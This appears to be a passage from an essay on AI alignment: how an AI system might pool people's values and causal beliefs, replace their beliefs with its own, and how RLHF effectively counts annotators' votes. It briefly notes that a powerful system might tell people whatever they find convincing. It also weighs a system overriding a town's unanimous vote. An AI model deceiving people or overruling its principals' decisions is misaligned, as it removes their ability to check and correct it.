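If a person scores outcomes by giving each feature a weight, with the weights in a list v, then the weights Ψᵀv on the richer features give exactly the same scores. For example, suppose the system describes harvests by tonnes of grain and tonnes of livestock. One villager thinks only about total food and values each tonne at 1, which in the system's terms gives weights of 1 for grain and 1 for livestock. Another thinks only about grain and values each tonne at 2, which gives weights of 2 and 0. Adding the two villagers' weights gives 3 for grain and 1 for livestock, even if they disagree completely about what causes a good harvest.

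Translation may work for some people and not for others. If the system's model contains no ghosts, it could give the happiness of ghosts a weight of zero, which ignores something a person cares about. Or it could choose a substitute, such as how the living remember the dead, which that person might reject. Either way, people whose concepts resemble the system's would have more influence. Adding up the weights also assumes that one villager's unit of value equals the other's. Any sum of utilities has this problem, and better translation doesn't solve it.

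### Replacing everyone's beliefs with better ones

After translating people's values, the system could judge every action by its own causal beliefs, which may be much more accurate than anyone else's. A strong argument for this is that people want their children to be safe, not just to believe that they are, and a better causal model helps to achieve that. Using the system's beliefs also avoids the clash between pooled beliefs and pooled values. If the system applies one set of beliefs to everyone's values and adds up the results, it will never choose an action when it expects another to be better for everyone.

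But it may turn down an action that everyone prefers given their own beliefs. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that closing the road would attract visitors. It then estimates that the closure is worth −0.1 each to Ann and Ben, so it leaves the road open. Ann and Ben each expected the closure to be worth 0.5, so they will think the system has made them worse off. Someone might not mind overruling them, since their agreement was spurious.

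A case in which people agree with each other is harder to dismiss. Suppose everyone in a town wants to avoid flu, believes a certain tonic prevents it, and votes to spend the health budget on the tonic. The system's model correctly predicts that the tonic won't work and that a vaccine would. Buying the vaccine would give the residents more of what they want, but it would override their unanimous decision. The system should first show them the evidence and let them vote again. If they still want the tonic, the system has to choose between protecting their health and respecting their vote, and they may also value making their own decisions.

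The residents also need a way to know that the system's beliefs are better. Christiano and colleagues wrote their report because a powerful system may know things that people can't check, and may tell them whatever they would find convincing. Replacing people's beliefs safely therefore depends on solving this problem.

Transferring values also depends on being able to separate people's values from their beliefs. Christiano and colleagues consider letting people adopt whatever changes to their Bayesian network would most improve its predictions. Ideally, the new network would add details about transistors and keep variables such as "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the most predictive network would have none of the familiar variables, and it's unclear how people could use it to answer questions about anything but the raw observations.

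### When causes are part of what people value

Even if the familiar variables survive, some valued things are partly defined by how they came about. Christiano and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a strawberry that grew on a plant, not one that a machine assembled from atoms. Similarly, if someone swapped a chair for a perfect copy, it would be wrong to say that nothing had happened to the chair. They also say that if AI appears to be keeping people safe, they really care about the causal history behind that appearance, because the people on camera might be actors or machines built to look human.

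Consent has the same structure. A patient's signature on a form expresses consent if the patient's own decision caused it, but not if a threat did, even though the signature looks the same. If a system discovers that a relative threatened the patient, it should conclude that there was no consent. This is an ordinary factual correction, because people still value consent and have learned that it was missing.

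Earned reward is a harder case. Suppose that someone wants prizes to go to people who earned them, and thinks that effort causes success and that nothing outside a person's control causes effort. In this person's causal model, "succeeded through effort" and "succeeded through nothing but their own doing" describe the same winners. The system then finds that upbringing strongly affects how hard people try:

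Upbringing → effort → success

The arrow from effort to success was right, but the two descriptions no longer fit all the same people. A winner whose school taught her to work hard fits the first but not the second. The person's original value doesn't determine which description matters, because the person never had to choose between them, and the better causal model doesn't determine it either. A system that promised to correct people's beliefs and leave their values alone can't do so here without asking them what they want now.

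Two people who once agreed about prizes may give different answers. Adding the café and the birds to the council's graph showed that Ann and Ben had the same values after all, but correcting a causal model can also create a disagreement about values.

In other cases, looking at causes can show that people with different beliefs want the same thing. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about flu viruses and people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real was causing the kind of pattern that people explain by miasma. They would not want it to say this if someone had poisoned the guests. This treats "miasma" as a name for whatever causes the pattern. On this reading, a person who wants a home free of miasma and a neighbour who wants one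 free of viruses want the same thing. But if the first person just dislikes foul air, a home free of viruses won't be enough, so the system would need to know why each person wants what they do. Christiano and colleagues regard the right answer about miasma as a philosophical question, not a problem for machine learning, which seems right.

### Doing without a global model

D'Acunto and Battiloro would reject the search for a single source model because they consider it ill-posed to ask for the one true causal model. D'Acunto and colleagues contrast this view with the usual setting in causal AI, where one true model governs the environment and each agent learns about it separately. They give the example of people who refuse to join a clinical trial because a similar treatment went badly for friends or relatives. In their approach, shared causal knowledge emerges only as people align their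 models with each other.

One advantage of this is that nobody has to give up their own variables. Takahashi adds that differences between models help a society notice its mistakes, since each model can reveal errors that others don't. Merging the models could remove the concern that would have exposed a bad policy.

D'Acunto and Battiloro say that their view isn't relativism and doesn't undermine the meaning of things. This qualification matters because "ill-posed" could mean two things. It could mean that there is no uniquely correct set of variables, which is reasonable, since a model of total food and a model of grain and livestock can both be accurate. It could also mean that there is no fact about what an intervention would do, but there normally is one once people have fixed their variables and the intervention. Guards on the fields would either prevent a famine this year or not, so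 if two people disagree about whether they would, at least one of them is wrong.

The approach also doesn't determine what an AI system should do. A system that helps people understand each other can leave their models as they are, but one with a budget for either a truce or guards must give some weight to each person's predictions to choose between them. D'Acunto and colleagues' procedure for spreading beliefs through a network also needs such weights.

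### Settling it by a fair procedure

Perhaps people don't need a common causal model if they can accept the way a decision was made. Voters accept the results of elections without agreeing on what the winner's policies will do. On this view, there are many reasonable ways to combine people's models and values, and the choice between them is political. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI developers already make such choices, often without saying so. In the standard method for training language models on human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a common truth, but if they really disagree, training the reward model is in effect a way of counting their votes.

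With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose that three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to the others by | Borda score | Majority contests won |
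|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: 60%, C: 60% | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | A: 40%, C: 100% | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | A: 40%, B: 0% | 0.2 | 0 |

B has the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which amounts to ranking answers by the number of majority contests they win and puts A first. So a seemingly technical data preparation step can change which answer the model learns to give. Halpern, Micha and colleagues want developers to choose such rules openly and give their reasons, and this is a strong argument for treating alignment as a question of procedure.

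However, most of the methods they survey use only the annotators' preferences between pairs of responses, which don't show whether someone chose an answer because of their values or their beliefs about what it would cause. If the three annotators prefer A because they wrongly believe that its advice would prevent a famine, the vote counts their mistaken belief as part of their values. We could ask people about causes and values separately, perhaps with experts settling the causes and citizens settling the values. But pooling the two separately can still lead a group to reject an option that all its members prefer.

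Another possibility is to let people set different targets. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), recent work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect a variety of values, removes the need for a single target in this way. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a version in which a model gives varied answers that together reflect the views of a population. It contrasts this with "jury pluralism", which combines the preferences of everyone whose opinion should count. The paper favours a decentralised system with many sources of authority over AI.

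Separate targets work well when people can have separate outcomes, as when two users ask a chatbot for different kinds of advice. But two villages on the same river have to share one decision about whether to build a dam. For shared decisions, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that in formal models with several principals, no single objective satisfies everyone. Someone then has to decide who votes, on what, and whether experts or an AI system may overrule the voters on questions of cause and effect. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* credits Atoosa Kasirzadeh with including this question of authority in the problem of alignment. People who disagree about causes may well disagree about who should have authority too, since a resident who thinks the experts have misunderstood the river has little reason to let them decide what the dam would do.
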